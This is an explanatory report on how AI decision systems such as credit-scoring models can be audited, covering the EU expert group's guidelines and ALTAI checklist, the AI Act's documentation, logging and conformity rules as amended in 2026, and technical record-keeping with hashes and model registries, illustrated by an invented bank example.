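# Auditability of AI decision systems: development records, training data provenance, decision logs and outside audits

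## What the EU expert group meant by auditability

An AI decision system takes in data about a person or a case and produces a decision, or a recommendation that somebody then acts on. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sort job applications. A system is auditable if someone can assess its algorithms, data and design processes and reach a supported conclusion about them. An auditor needs records of how developers built the system, where its training data came from, what it decided in each case, and what happened to people afterwards. Most of these records have to exist before the audit begins. The organisation must also be willing, or obliged, to let an outsider examine the system.

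One of the best-known European statements of these demands comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in June 2018. Its 52 members came from companies, universities, consumer organisations, trade unions and other bodies. Smuha, who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission wanted it to produce ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and policy recommendations for governments.

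The group set out its view of auditability in two documents. The Commission publishes both, but the group alone is responsible for their content. The group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability, which includes auditability. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) followed on 17 July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 participants. Developers and users of AI can use this checklist to assess their own systems against the seven requirements.

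### The questions in ALTAI

ALTAI has only two questions under the heading of auditability. The High-Level Expert Group on AI first asks whether an organisation has mechanisms that make its system easier to audit, such as a way to trace how developers built the system, knowledge of where the training data came from, and logs of the system's processes, outcomes, and good and bad effects. It then asks whether independent third parties can audit the system. The introduction to the questions adds that independent audits should be possible for any system that affects fundamental rights, including safety-critical systems.

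Some of the questions an auditor would care about most are elsewhere in the list, under transparency, where the group put traceability. The group asks whether the organisation can trace which data the system used to reach a particular decision and which model or rules led to it, and whether it keeps adequate logs of decisions and recommendations. It also asks for continuous checks on the quality of the system's inputs and outputs. In footnotes, it suggests counting missing values, spotting breaks in the data supply, or testing whether scores fall within the expected range.

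Under risk management, the group again raises outside auditing, asking whether the organisation foresees external guidance or third-party audits of its ethics and accountability measures. A sub-question asks whether those third parties stay involved after development ends. This matters more than its placement suggests, because a model can change many times after the first auditor has left.

An organisation that filled in only the auditability page could therefore answer yes twice and still be unable to reconstruct one decision.

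### From the draft to the final list

The group reached this wording in stages. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released for comment on 18 December, had ten requirements instead of seven. Its only question about audits under accountability was whether the organisation foresaw an "(external) auditing" of the system. Most of the substance was under transparency, where the group asked for a traceability mechanism that would make the system auditable, "particularly in critical situations", and listed the documents it wanted. For a system that learns from data, these were to show how its makers gathered and selected the training data, including any criteria for leaving records in or out, and what types of personal data it contained. The makers were to give a similar account of the test data, and to supply the decisions the system took and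 those it would take in different cases, for instance for other subgroups.

The Guidelines of April 2019 moved auditability to accountability and kept traceability under transparency. Their assessment list was a trial version. Smuha writes that the group had wanted to test it on a few real uses before releasing it, but didn't have time because of a nine-month deadline. Organisations instead tested the list after publication, from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and reported back, some through questionnaires and fifty in long interviews. In the trial version, the group gave traceability and the logging of processes and outcomes as its examples of mechanisms that help auditability. It asked about independent audits only for applications that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical applications.

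By July 2020 the group had added the sourcing of training data and the system's positive and negative impact to the examples. It had also dropped the restriction from the question about independent third parties, which now applies to any system, although in the paragraph above it the group still calls for independent audit only where fundamental rights are at stake. The 2018 draft is still the better guide to what the documentation should contain, because ALTAI covers more topics in less detail. ALTAI lists "the sourcing of training data" without indicating that this includes selection criteria, and the group removed the request for the decisions a system would take in other cases from the traceability questions.

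### A bank as an example

The following example is invented. A bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The bank handles 40,000 applications a year and changes the model three times a year. In the vocabulary of the EU AI Act, the software company, which developed the system and sells it under its own name, is the provider, and the bank, which uses it, is the deployer. The path from raw data to somebody's loan looks like this:

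source data → training → model → decision → human review → outcome

The source data are records of past loans and how borrowers repaid them. Their provenance is where they came from, who collected them and on what terms. The software company cleans the records, joins them to other data, drops some and labels the rest as repaid or defaulted. These steps are the lineage of the training data. Training turns the data into a model, which needs a version number because another will replace it within months. When somebody applies for a loan, the model returns a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a recommendation to lend or refuse. The decision log is the automatic record of that step. A loan officer then looks at the recommendation and can overrule it. The outcome record covers whether the borrower repaid, whether a refused applicant appealed, whether the bank corrected a mistake, and whether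 anyone came to harm.

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant in May and she complains in November. If the model changes at even intervals, each version handles about 13,300 applications, and the version that scored her has since been replaced once, perhaps twice. To trace her case, the bank needs to know which version was running in May, what data it received about her, what cut-off applied and whether the loan officer changed anything. It needs the software company's help to trace the training data behind that version. The bank's ability to establish which model or rules led to a decision therefore depends partly on its contract with that company.

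Version changes also complicate the audit itself. Commenting on the 2018 draft in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, Loi (2019) asked whether retraining an algorithm, even after a single change to its training data, makes it a different system, so that people should reconsider their trust in it. In ALTAI the group leaves that judgement to the organisation, asking under technical robustness whether it has a mechanism for deciding when a change to the system merits a new review. The bank could decide that all three of its yearly changes need a new review, or that none of them do.

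### Auditability, traceability and explanation

ALTAI's glossary defines auditability as the ability of a system to undergo an assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes. Taken literally, this definition would include a system that an auditor studied for a month and still could not tell whether it worked as described. The definition therefore needs the stronger condition that the auditor can reach a supported conclusion, favourable or not.

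Traceability is narrower than auditability. It is the ability to follow a decision back to the model version, data, rules and human choices that produced it. The glossary entry describes tracing forward, from a data input through sampling, labelling and processing to a decision, but the group's questions about single decisions start from the decision and work back, as a complaint does. The bank might be able to trace every one of its 40,000 yearly decisions and still not be auditable, if it let nobody outside see the records or if an outsider could not test whether they were true. It is harder to imagine the bank being auditable without being traceable, at least when the audit concerns individual cases. An auditor without logs could submit test applications and study the results, but could not establish what happened to a particular applicant in May.

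The group calls a system explainable if someone can explain how it works, in non-technical terms, to a person without specialist skills. Telling the applicant that her short time in her current job lowered her score would be an explanation because it gives a reason, whereas telling her that a certain version of the model scored her on 14 May, using the income she had typed in, would be a trace. The group uses "transparency" as an umbrella term for traceability, explainability and open communication about what the system cannot do.

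The difference between a trace and an explanation matters because for some models only the trace is available. Training a neural network sets its parameters to numerical values that people find hard to relate to its results, and in 2018 the group described this as an open research problem. ALTAI accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model gave a particular output, and calls such cases "blackboxes". For these it instead proposes traceability, auditability and clear communication about the system's capabilities, provided the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The group considers that how much explanation a system needs depends on the context and on how badly a wrong output could hurt someone.

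The High-Level Expert Group on AI explained the substitution in its draft. It wrote that a trace cannot always show why a system reached a decision but can show how the decision came about, which lets people reason about what went wrong and prevent a repeat.

This seems right for finding faults. If the bank's system had read the applicant's monthly income as her annual income, a good log would expose the error even though nobody could interpret the model's parameters. But the group also wants explanations so that people can contest decisions, and a log that only an auditor sees gives the applicant no grounds for doing so. Replacing the explanation with a log may be tolerable if an audit actually takes place and she hears about the findings, but the group requires neither.

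### What the group left open

The group asks for "adequate" logging practices but does not define "adequate". The bank could keep 40,000 lines a year, each with a date, a score and a result, or it could store every input, the model version, the cut-off and the loan officer's changes for ten years. It could answer yes in either case. Fuller logs can also conflict with data minimisation, which the group lists among its privacy measures. Loi had raised this objection to the draft, arguing that keeping track of all the data that go into a system, and documenting every decision and the process behind it, may clash with the privacy of the people affected.

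The group does not define independence either. Its glossary defines an audit as an "independent examination" that gives third-party assurance, which is hard to reconcile with its mention elsewhere of internal auditors. The closest it comes to a test is its entry on AI ethics review boards, whose members should be free of economic influence and have access to information in proportion to their task, but it does not extend those conditions to auditors. If a consultancy helped the software company design the credit model and then offered to audit it for a yearly fee, nothing in ALTAI would disqualify it. The consultancy belongs to neither the provider nor the deployer, so it is an outside auditor in the ordinary sense. The group also does not say who should pay for an audit.

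The group addresses access in only one sentence, a caveat that auditability does not necessarily mean that information about business models and intellectual property must always be "openly available". The word "openly" matters because the caveat still allows a software company to hide its model from competitors but show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. However, the caveat does not give the auditor a right to see the model, and an auditor who can only submit test cases and read the scores will learn much less. The European Commission's own summary of the Guidelines adds to the uncertainty by listing AI business models among the things that should be transparent.

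The draft's passage on auditability did not contain this caveat. In a comment published by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues had pointed out that companies and governments often treat their models as secrets, and had asked how this could be reconciled with the demand for traceability. The later wording looks like a response. They had also asked how anyone would make sure that organisations followed the rules on traceability and auditability, but the group did not answer that question in ALTAI.

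### Whether a voluntary list achieves anything

An organisation that answers no faces no consequences. ALTAI is a self-assessment tool from which organisations may take the parts that suit them, and the group expressly declines to guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. The bank could fill in the list and show it to nobody. Some people who commented on the draft saw a worse danger in what they called "ethics-washing", where companies and governments might promote voluntary principles as a substitute for binding regulation in order to prevent it.

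Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make law, so the complaint is misdirected. The group also wrote in the Guidelines that the document was not meant to replace or deter regulation. On this account, the documents were a first step, and practice and legislation would have to follow.

The European Commission reported in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed the Guidelines as practical. People who later worked through ALTAI with development teams were less satisfied. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022) drew on assessments of facial recognition systems, tools for analysing sentiment on social media and other projects. They counted more than a hundred questions and knew of no established procedure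 for applying them. They found that the questions about data were so general that teams using them often failed to identify specific problems, and that a recommendation such as establishing mechanisms to ensure fairness did not lead to a concrete measure.

Their remedy was to keep ALTAI as the core and add to it. They mapped how data moves through a system, worked out who the system affects directly and indirectly, rated each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, and listed a countermeasure for each. The data map would help an auditor most. For the bank, it would show which loan records came from which lender and what the software company did with them, details that a yes to the question about sourcing leaves out. Maria Bielikova, one of the paper's six authors, was also a member of the expert group and helped revise ALTAI's transparency section, which contains the traceability questions.

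The group's membership also drew criticism. AlgorithmWatch counted 24 business representatives among the 52 members, against 17 academics, 5 people from civil society and 6 others. Smuha answers that the group adopted its texts by consensus, so no camp could impose its views on the rest. This is a fair but partial answer to the charge of capture, because consensus also lets a large camp hold out against wording it dislikes, even if the rules allowed a vote when agreement failed. That could be one reason the documents don't address costs and access rights, but that is a guess.

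The claim that law would follow has held up better. In June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines, the same group recommended that the EU consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, proposed in 2021, the Commission treated ALTAI as a minimum for the checks that certain systems must pass before sale, as Gavornik and colleagues note. The Act has since made part of what the group asked for legally binding for high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. This category includes credit scoring of individuals.

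## Which records and audits EU law requires

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned most of the expert group's requests about records into legal duties for high-risk systems, but it did much less about the request for independent audits. A company that sells a credit-scoring system will have to document how it built the system, describe the training data and include automatic logging. But the company will check its own compliance, and the Act doesn't require an outside audit.

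These duties do not bind the bank or its supplier yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the amended wording in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

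Credit scoring is high-risk because Annex III, the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals. That entry doesn't cover systems that score companies or systems that only detect financial fraud.

### Who counts as the provider

Most record-keeping duties fall on the provider (the software company in the invented example) rather than the deployer (the bank). However, under Article 25 the bank becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the system or makes a "substantial modification" to it. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check before sale) and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

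A bank may change its model three times a year. If the software company planned the changes and delivers each new version, it remains the provider. If the bank's own analysts retrained the model on data the company never assessed, and the new version no longer met the Act's requirements, the bank could take over all of the provider's duties. The software company would then have to give the bank enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. Trade secrets would remain legally protected, so the two companies could still disagree about how much to hand over.

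### Training data and technical documentation

The software company's duties begin with Article 10, on data governance. It has to know where its loan records came from and, because they are personal data, why they were originally collected. It must manage the steps that turned the records into training data, such as labelling and cleaning, and state what it assumes the data measure. It has to look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Another article lets it use sensitive personal data to look for those biases, under strict conditions. The finished datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

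The bank has a smaller duty under Article 26, which requires it to make sure that any input data it controls, such as an applicant's income, are relevant and sufficiently representative.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The provider must identify the version and its relation to earlier ones, describe each step of development, and explain its main design choices, including what the system optimises for and which trade-offs the provider made. It must also describe where the training data came from and how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. The documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, accuracy figures for particular groups, and a description of relevant changes over the system's life.

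This is closer to the group's 2018 draft than to ALTAI's briefer wording. Annex IV has no exact counterpart to the draft's request for the decisions a system would take in other cases, though test results for different groups cover part of it. Smaller providers may give less detail, using a simplified form that the Commission has to design. The Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many suppliers of credit models could qualify.

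The technical documentation is for public authorities and any outside body that assesses the system under the Act. The bank receives instructions for use instead. Article 13 requires these to cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs. They need to include information about the training data only "when appropriate". A bank that wants the full documentation has to negotiate for it.

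Under Article 18, the software company must keep its technical and quality management system documentation for ten years after the AI system goes on the market or into service. Member States decide how the documents remain available if the company goes bankrupt before then. The rule is less clear for a product that changes three times a year. If all the versions count as one system, the ten years start with the first version, so after nine years of sales the company would have to keep the documents on its newest version for only one more year.

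An authority may demand access to the training data, but Article 18 does not list datasets among the records a provider must keep for ten years. The provider must have a data retention procedure as part of its quality management, and data protection law may require it to delete personal data it no longer needs. Someone investigating an old model could therefore find only a description of its training data.

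### Automatic logs

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. This is a design requirement, so it falls on the provider. The log must record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that allow both the provider and the deployer to monitor the system in use.

For credit scoring, the Act does not specify the log any further. It does not list the applicant's data, the model version, the score or the cut-off as things to record. Only one kind of system has a list of minimum fields, namely remote biometric identification, which identifies people from a distance, typically by comparing them with a reference database. Its logs must contain:

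- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data for which the search found a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Even this list leaves out the input for searches that found no match. An auditor with only the minimum fields could examine false matches but could not find people the system had failed to identify.

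A log that satisfies Article 12 may well let the bank trace individual decisions, as the expert group wanted, because monitoring a system is hard without knowing which version produced a score. But the Act requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which is hardly more specific than the group's "adequate" logging.

Both companies must keep the logs under their control. The general rule, in Article 19 for providers and Article 26(6) for deployers, is that they keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The bank's system scored the applicant on 14 May, so the six-month minimum ends on 14 November. If she complained at the end of November, a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted the record. She could argue that six months is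 too short to be appropriate for credit decisions. This seems a strong argument when loans run for years, but the Act does not settle it.

Financial institutions such as banks must keep their logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, and the Act does not set a number of years for them. The software company is not a financial institution, so the six-month minimum applies to any logs on its own servers. Its part of the trace could therefore disappear long before the bank's. The bank can avoid this by setting a common retention period in its contract with the company.

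### Effects on people, monitoring and incidents

The expert group had also wanted organisations to log a system's good and bad effects. The Act has no equivalent for good effects and deals with bad ones mainly through forecasts, monitoring and reports of serious incidents.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These are mostly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but the duty also covers any deployer that scores the credit of individuals, such as a bank. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment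 when the facts change. Article 27 does not specify how long the bank must keep the assessment.

After the sale, the software company is mainly responsible for monitoring. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, to check that the system still complies. Some of these data may come from deployers. The bank must also monitor the system and inform the company where relevant, although it meets the monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance. Neither Article 72 nor the article that sets the bank's duties specifically requires the bank to report that a refused applicant won an appeal, or that a loan officer often overruled the system. The company might therefore have thorough records of the system's accuracy but know little about what happened to applicants.

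The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the ten-year retention period covers it. The original Act required the Commission to set a mandatory template for these plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union argues that providers will be able to fit the plan to their own organisation, but an auditor or authority comparing several providers can no longer count on a common format.

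Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last category matters most for a credit system. If the model unlawfully refused people because of their ethnic origin, the software company would have to report it to the authority as soon as it had established a probable link to the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A bank that discovers a serious incident has to inform the software company immediately, and then the authority.

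Under the same article, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is useful for a model that the bank replaces about every four months, because a routine update could otherwise remove the fault before anyone had examined it. The rule covers only serious incidents, and a single refusal caused by a misread income would probably not count as one.

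### What the authorities may see

For systems that banks use to provide financial services, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Article 74 gives the supervisor full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as it needs them for its task. It can get this access remotely, for instance through a software interface. On a reasoned request, it can also obtain the logs that the provider controls. The bank has a general duty to cooperate with the supervisor.

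Source code is harder to obtain. The supervisor must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and audits based on the company's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Article 74 does not mention the model's learned parameters, which determine the scores much more than the surrounding code does. A supervisor could argue that its right to use "relevant technical means and tools" covers the parameters, but a supplier might contest this.

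Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain information and documents on Annex III systems when their mandate requires it. Since the Omnibus, their requests under the Act go to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or the bank where necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether somebody has broken the law, the public body can ask the authority to organise tests of the system. The public body also keeps any powers it has under other laws to approach companies directly.

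Everyone who obtains information in this way must protect trade secrets. The Act thus applies the expert group's caveat about intellectual property by letting the supervisor see information that is kept from competitors. Article 74 does not directly benefit the applicant. The bank must tell her that it uses a high-risk system on her application, but she would have to rely on other provisions, such as data protection law, to see her own record.

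### Who checks that a system complies

Before sale, each high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment under Article 43. The outcome depends heavily on what the system is for.

For almost all uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, hiring and education, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone. Under this procedure, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and uses its technical documentation to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. It keeps the declaration for ten years.

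Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a Member State. Their providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or, where applicable, the Commission's common specifications, which can stand in for missing standards. Otherwise, they must use a notified body, whose certificates last for up to four years. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, is assessed under the existing law for the product. That law often provides for an outside body, but the Omnibus stresses that including high-risk AI does not by itself remove a manufacturer's option of relying on standards instead.

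A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the software company would carry out itself. The company can reduce the number of new assessments by describing foreseeable updates in advance in the technical documentation. For systems that go on learning after sale, changes planned this way are not substantial modifications under the Act. The bank's three yearly changes could therefore require three new assessments a year, or none if the company had planned them properly.

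The expert group had called for independent audits wherever fundamental rights are at stake. The Act requires a bank to assess the impact of credit scoring on those rights, but it does not require an independent audit of the scoring system before or after sale. It also gives consumer groups, researchers and auditors hired by the bank no right to examine the system. By contrast, the Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, and New York City's law requires audits of hiring tools.

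One can defend internal control on the grounds that the provider knows its system best, outside bodies with the right skills are scarce, and the supervisor can still investigate later. But the supervisor must choose which systems to examine, and a mistaken self-assessment may go unnoticed if nobody complains. Lawmakers seem to have anticipated some of this, since the Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available.

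The Omnibus adds one role for outside auditors. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, may, but need not, appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the AI systems it oversees. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms or search engines. An ordinary credit model would not be covered.

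The technical documentation still makes a voluntary audit easier, because much of what an auditor would ask for will already exist. To use it, the bank needs a contract clause that lets an outside auditor see the documentation, the logs and, preferably, the model.

### The delay and the systems already in use

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

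The new dates apply only to the classification of systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. The articles on monitoring, incident reports and authorities' access still apply from the general date of August 2026, but they can have little effect on credit scoring before December 2027, because the rules that classify it as high-risk do not apply until then.

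The European Union says it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. It says keeping the old date would have raised costs and led countries to apply the law differently. The Commission had proposed that the duties apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with the dates now in the Act as the latest possible start. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected that plan in favour of fixed dates.

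These reasons are stronger for some systems than for others. A biometric provider without standards has to bring in a notified body, which may be hard to find while Member States are late in setting up systems to designate them. The software company in the example would assess itself with or without standards, and it can document its data and keep logs without a template. Meanwhile, applicants lose protection. Over sixteen months the bank handles about 53,000 applications and changes its model four times, and the Act does not require either company to log any of those decisions. Other laws still apply, but they were already in force when the EU decided that high-risk systems needed their own rules. The case for postponing every duty at once therefore looks weak to me for credit scoring, even if delaying outside assessments made sense.

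The rules for existing systems make the effects of the delay worse. Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explains that one lawful sale before that date covers every later unit of the same type and model. If the software company sold its first copy in November 2027, another bank could buy the same system in 2029, and neither the company nor that bank would have to meet the high-risk rules as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but those for private banks have none.

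Much then depends on what counts as a significant change. Orrick treats it as a substantial modification, but the Act defines that term by reference to an initial conformity assessment, which an older system never had. Retraining the same model on newer loan records might leave the design unchanged, but adding customers' account transactions as an input would probably change it. With three changes a year, the bank and its supplier will have to make this judgement often, and they have a financial reason to call each change minor.

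### The unfinished logging standards

Two standards should eventually give Article 12 more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft written with the AI Act in mind. Voting on an earlier draft of the international standard closed on 11 February 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. By June it had become a final draft, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture*. A version of the European text dated May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to the national standards bodies for comment, a stage called enquiry. In autumn 2026 the international standard was still a final draft and the European one was going through approval.

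*A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, describes the European draft. The draft requires that the choice of events to log be based on a risk assessment, that the logs support monitoring by providers and deployers, and that the instructions for use explain the logs. It also has special provisions for remote biometric identification and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further guidance. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* notes that the draft is not specific to any sector, so the software company will probably still have to work out for itself which events matter in lending.

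A standard becomes legally "harmonised" when European standards bodies adopt it at the Commission's request and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, authorities then presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). They can still find that the system does not comply, for instance because the standard itself has shortcomings. Following only the international version of the standard does not create this presumption.

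Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method must describe in its technical documentation how it meets the requirements. For the software company, a logging standard would therefore mainly reduce legal uncertainty. It would also give auditors a common benchmark, since "appropriate" logging is hard to assess when each supplier defines it for itself.

### The records in the bank's case

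The table applies the amended Act to the invented bank, assuming the software company remains the provider and the high-risk rules apply to the system. "Supervisor" means the financial supervisor acting as market surveillance authority. Equality bodies and similar authorities can request documents through the supervisor.

| Record | Who owes it | How long it is kept | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
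| Technical documentation, including the description of training data and the monitoring plan | Software company | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | Supervisor |
| Quality management documentation | Software company | 10 years, as above | Supervisor |
| Declaration of conformity | Software company | 10 years, as above | Supervisor |
| Training, validation and test data | Software company | No period in Article 18 | Supervisor, where necessary for its task |
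| Source code | Software company | No period in Article 18 | Supervisor, if it needs the code and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
| Logs under the software company's control | Software company | Appropriate period, at least 6 months unless other law provides otherwise | Supervisor, on a reasoned request |
| Logs under the bank's control | Bank | As part of its records under financial services law | Supervisor |
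| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Bank | No period in Article 27 | Bank must send the results to the supervisor |
| Serious incident report | Software company, which the bank must alert | No retention period in Article 73; report due within 15 days, sooner in the gravest cases | Software company must send it to the supervisor |

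## Recording how a system was built

Suppose the applicant refused on 14 May complains in late November. An auditor who has never met the developers must then find out which model scored her and why they built it that way. By then the bank in the invented example has replaced the model twice, and some of its developers may have left. The technical documentation that the AI Act requires describes the system, but the auditor must also connect that description to the model file that was running on 14 May.

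### Fixed identifiers

A development record can identify a model file by its cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula calculates from the file's contents. A label such as "version 3" is not enough, because somebody can attach it to a different file. The same contents always give the same hash. The widely used SHA-256 formula turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor who has the hash of a model from March can hash the file she receives in November and check whether it is the same file. A match doesn't show that the model is any good, and a hash cannot restore a deleted file.

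Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call an identifier stable over a given context, such as a period of time or a group of users, if it always leads to the same configuration within that context. Their examples come from Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. The hash of a commit (a saved state of the code) always leads to the same contents. A branch name moves to the newest commit by design, and a tag points to the same commit only until somebody moves it. They call an audit finding "unbound" if it rests on an unstable identifier. Such a finding may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can later work out which system that was.

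For each version, the software company should hash the training and test data, the code, the configuration, the trained model and the test report. The configuration includes settings such as the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices in training. DVC, a free tool, tracks large data and model files alongside the code in Git, so that one commit identifies the exact bytes of every input, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Developers often combine it with MLflow, another free tool, which logs the settings and results of each training run and includes a model registry.

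### Linking the records

A model registry is a catalogue of trained models that shows which version is in testing, in use or retired. Each entry should point to the data, code, configuration and tests behind that version. W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for such links, lets a developer record which dataset a training run used, which model it generated and who was responsible. The auditor can then trace the model back to the loan records.

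She also needs a link in the other direction, to the live system. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reliable lineage must show that the data, code, configuration and model approved during validation match those in use. Some of the systems it covers combine the hashes of these files into a single hash, called a Merkle root, which changes if any file changes. The bank could then approve that hash and check the release it receives against it.

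To help answer the question about 14 May, the scoring server can calculate the model file's hash whenever it loads a model and save the hash with the time. The auditor then doesn't have to trust a release calendar, which shows only what the company planned.

### Human decisions, and one filled record

Hashes can show which model was running but not why the company chose it. To explain the choice, someone has to record who approved the model and on what conditions, which controls the company waived, and which alternatives it rejected. Developers have little reason to keep the rejected alternatives, so they are easily lost. But training seldom produces one model that is clearly best, and an auditor who sees only the chosen model cannot tell what the company gave up.

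The following record for the bank's third model version is invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Credit model, version 3, replacing version 2 |
| Model file | 7c1e…a904 |
| Training data | Loan records, release 5: 19bd…77f0 |
| Test data | Loan records held back from training: 83aa…1c6e |
| Code | Git commit e40a…5b12 |
| Configuration | b2d7…90fe; random seed 4127; file lists software versions and processor type |
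| Test result | Ranks a repaid loan above a defaulted one in 78% of pairs (version 2: 77%); report c3f8…22d1 names model file 7c1e…a904 |
| Rejected alternative | Same model without "time in current job": 77%, and fewer refusals of applicants under 30. Head of modelling rejected it on 12 February because of lower accuracy |
| Waiver | No separate test for applicants who recently moved from abroad, because of too few records. Software company's risk officer granted it on 16 February; expires 15 June |
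| Supplier's approval | Software company's head of product, 18 February |
| Bank's approval | Credit risk committee, 24 February, for personal loans up to €25,000 |
| Cut-off | 620, set by the same committee |
| In use | 2 March to 1 July; server reported 7c1e…a904 on loading |

This record answers both of the auditor's questions. Version 3 scored the applicant, and her short time in her current job lowered her score. The company had considered a model without that input but rejected it because it was one percentage point less accurate. The auditor can now ask whether that was a good enough reason. The auditor can also see an unreported mistake. The bank kept using the model for 16 days after the waiver expired on 15 June, on about 1,750 applications.

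### An audit trail for development

A single record like this is a summary. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose collecting the underlying events as they happen. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage to a customer. They write that in many organisations the information needed to investigate such a case is scattered across training records, configuration files and emails.

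Their framework sets out what to record at each stage:

| Stage | Events and decisions to record |
|---|---|
| Training the original model | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, training settings, tests, approval to train and to release |
| Choosing a model to build on | Exact version, how the organisation obtained it, licence, supplier documents consulted, intended and excluded uses, responsible owner |
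| Adapting and testing it | Dataset version and permission to use it, changes to instructions or settings, test results and their scope, decision to release |
| Putting it into use | Time and place, version, live settings, who may change it or restore an older version, limits such as a pilot group |
| Operating it | Updates and the reasons for them, periodic checks, incidents, who responded and how |

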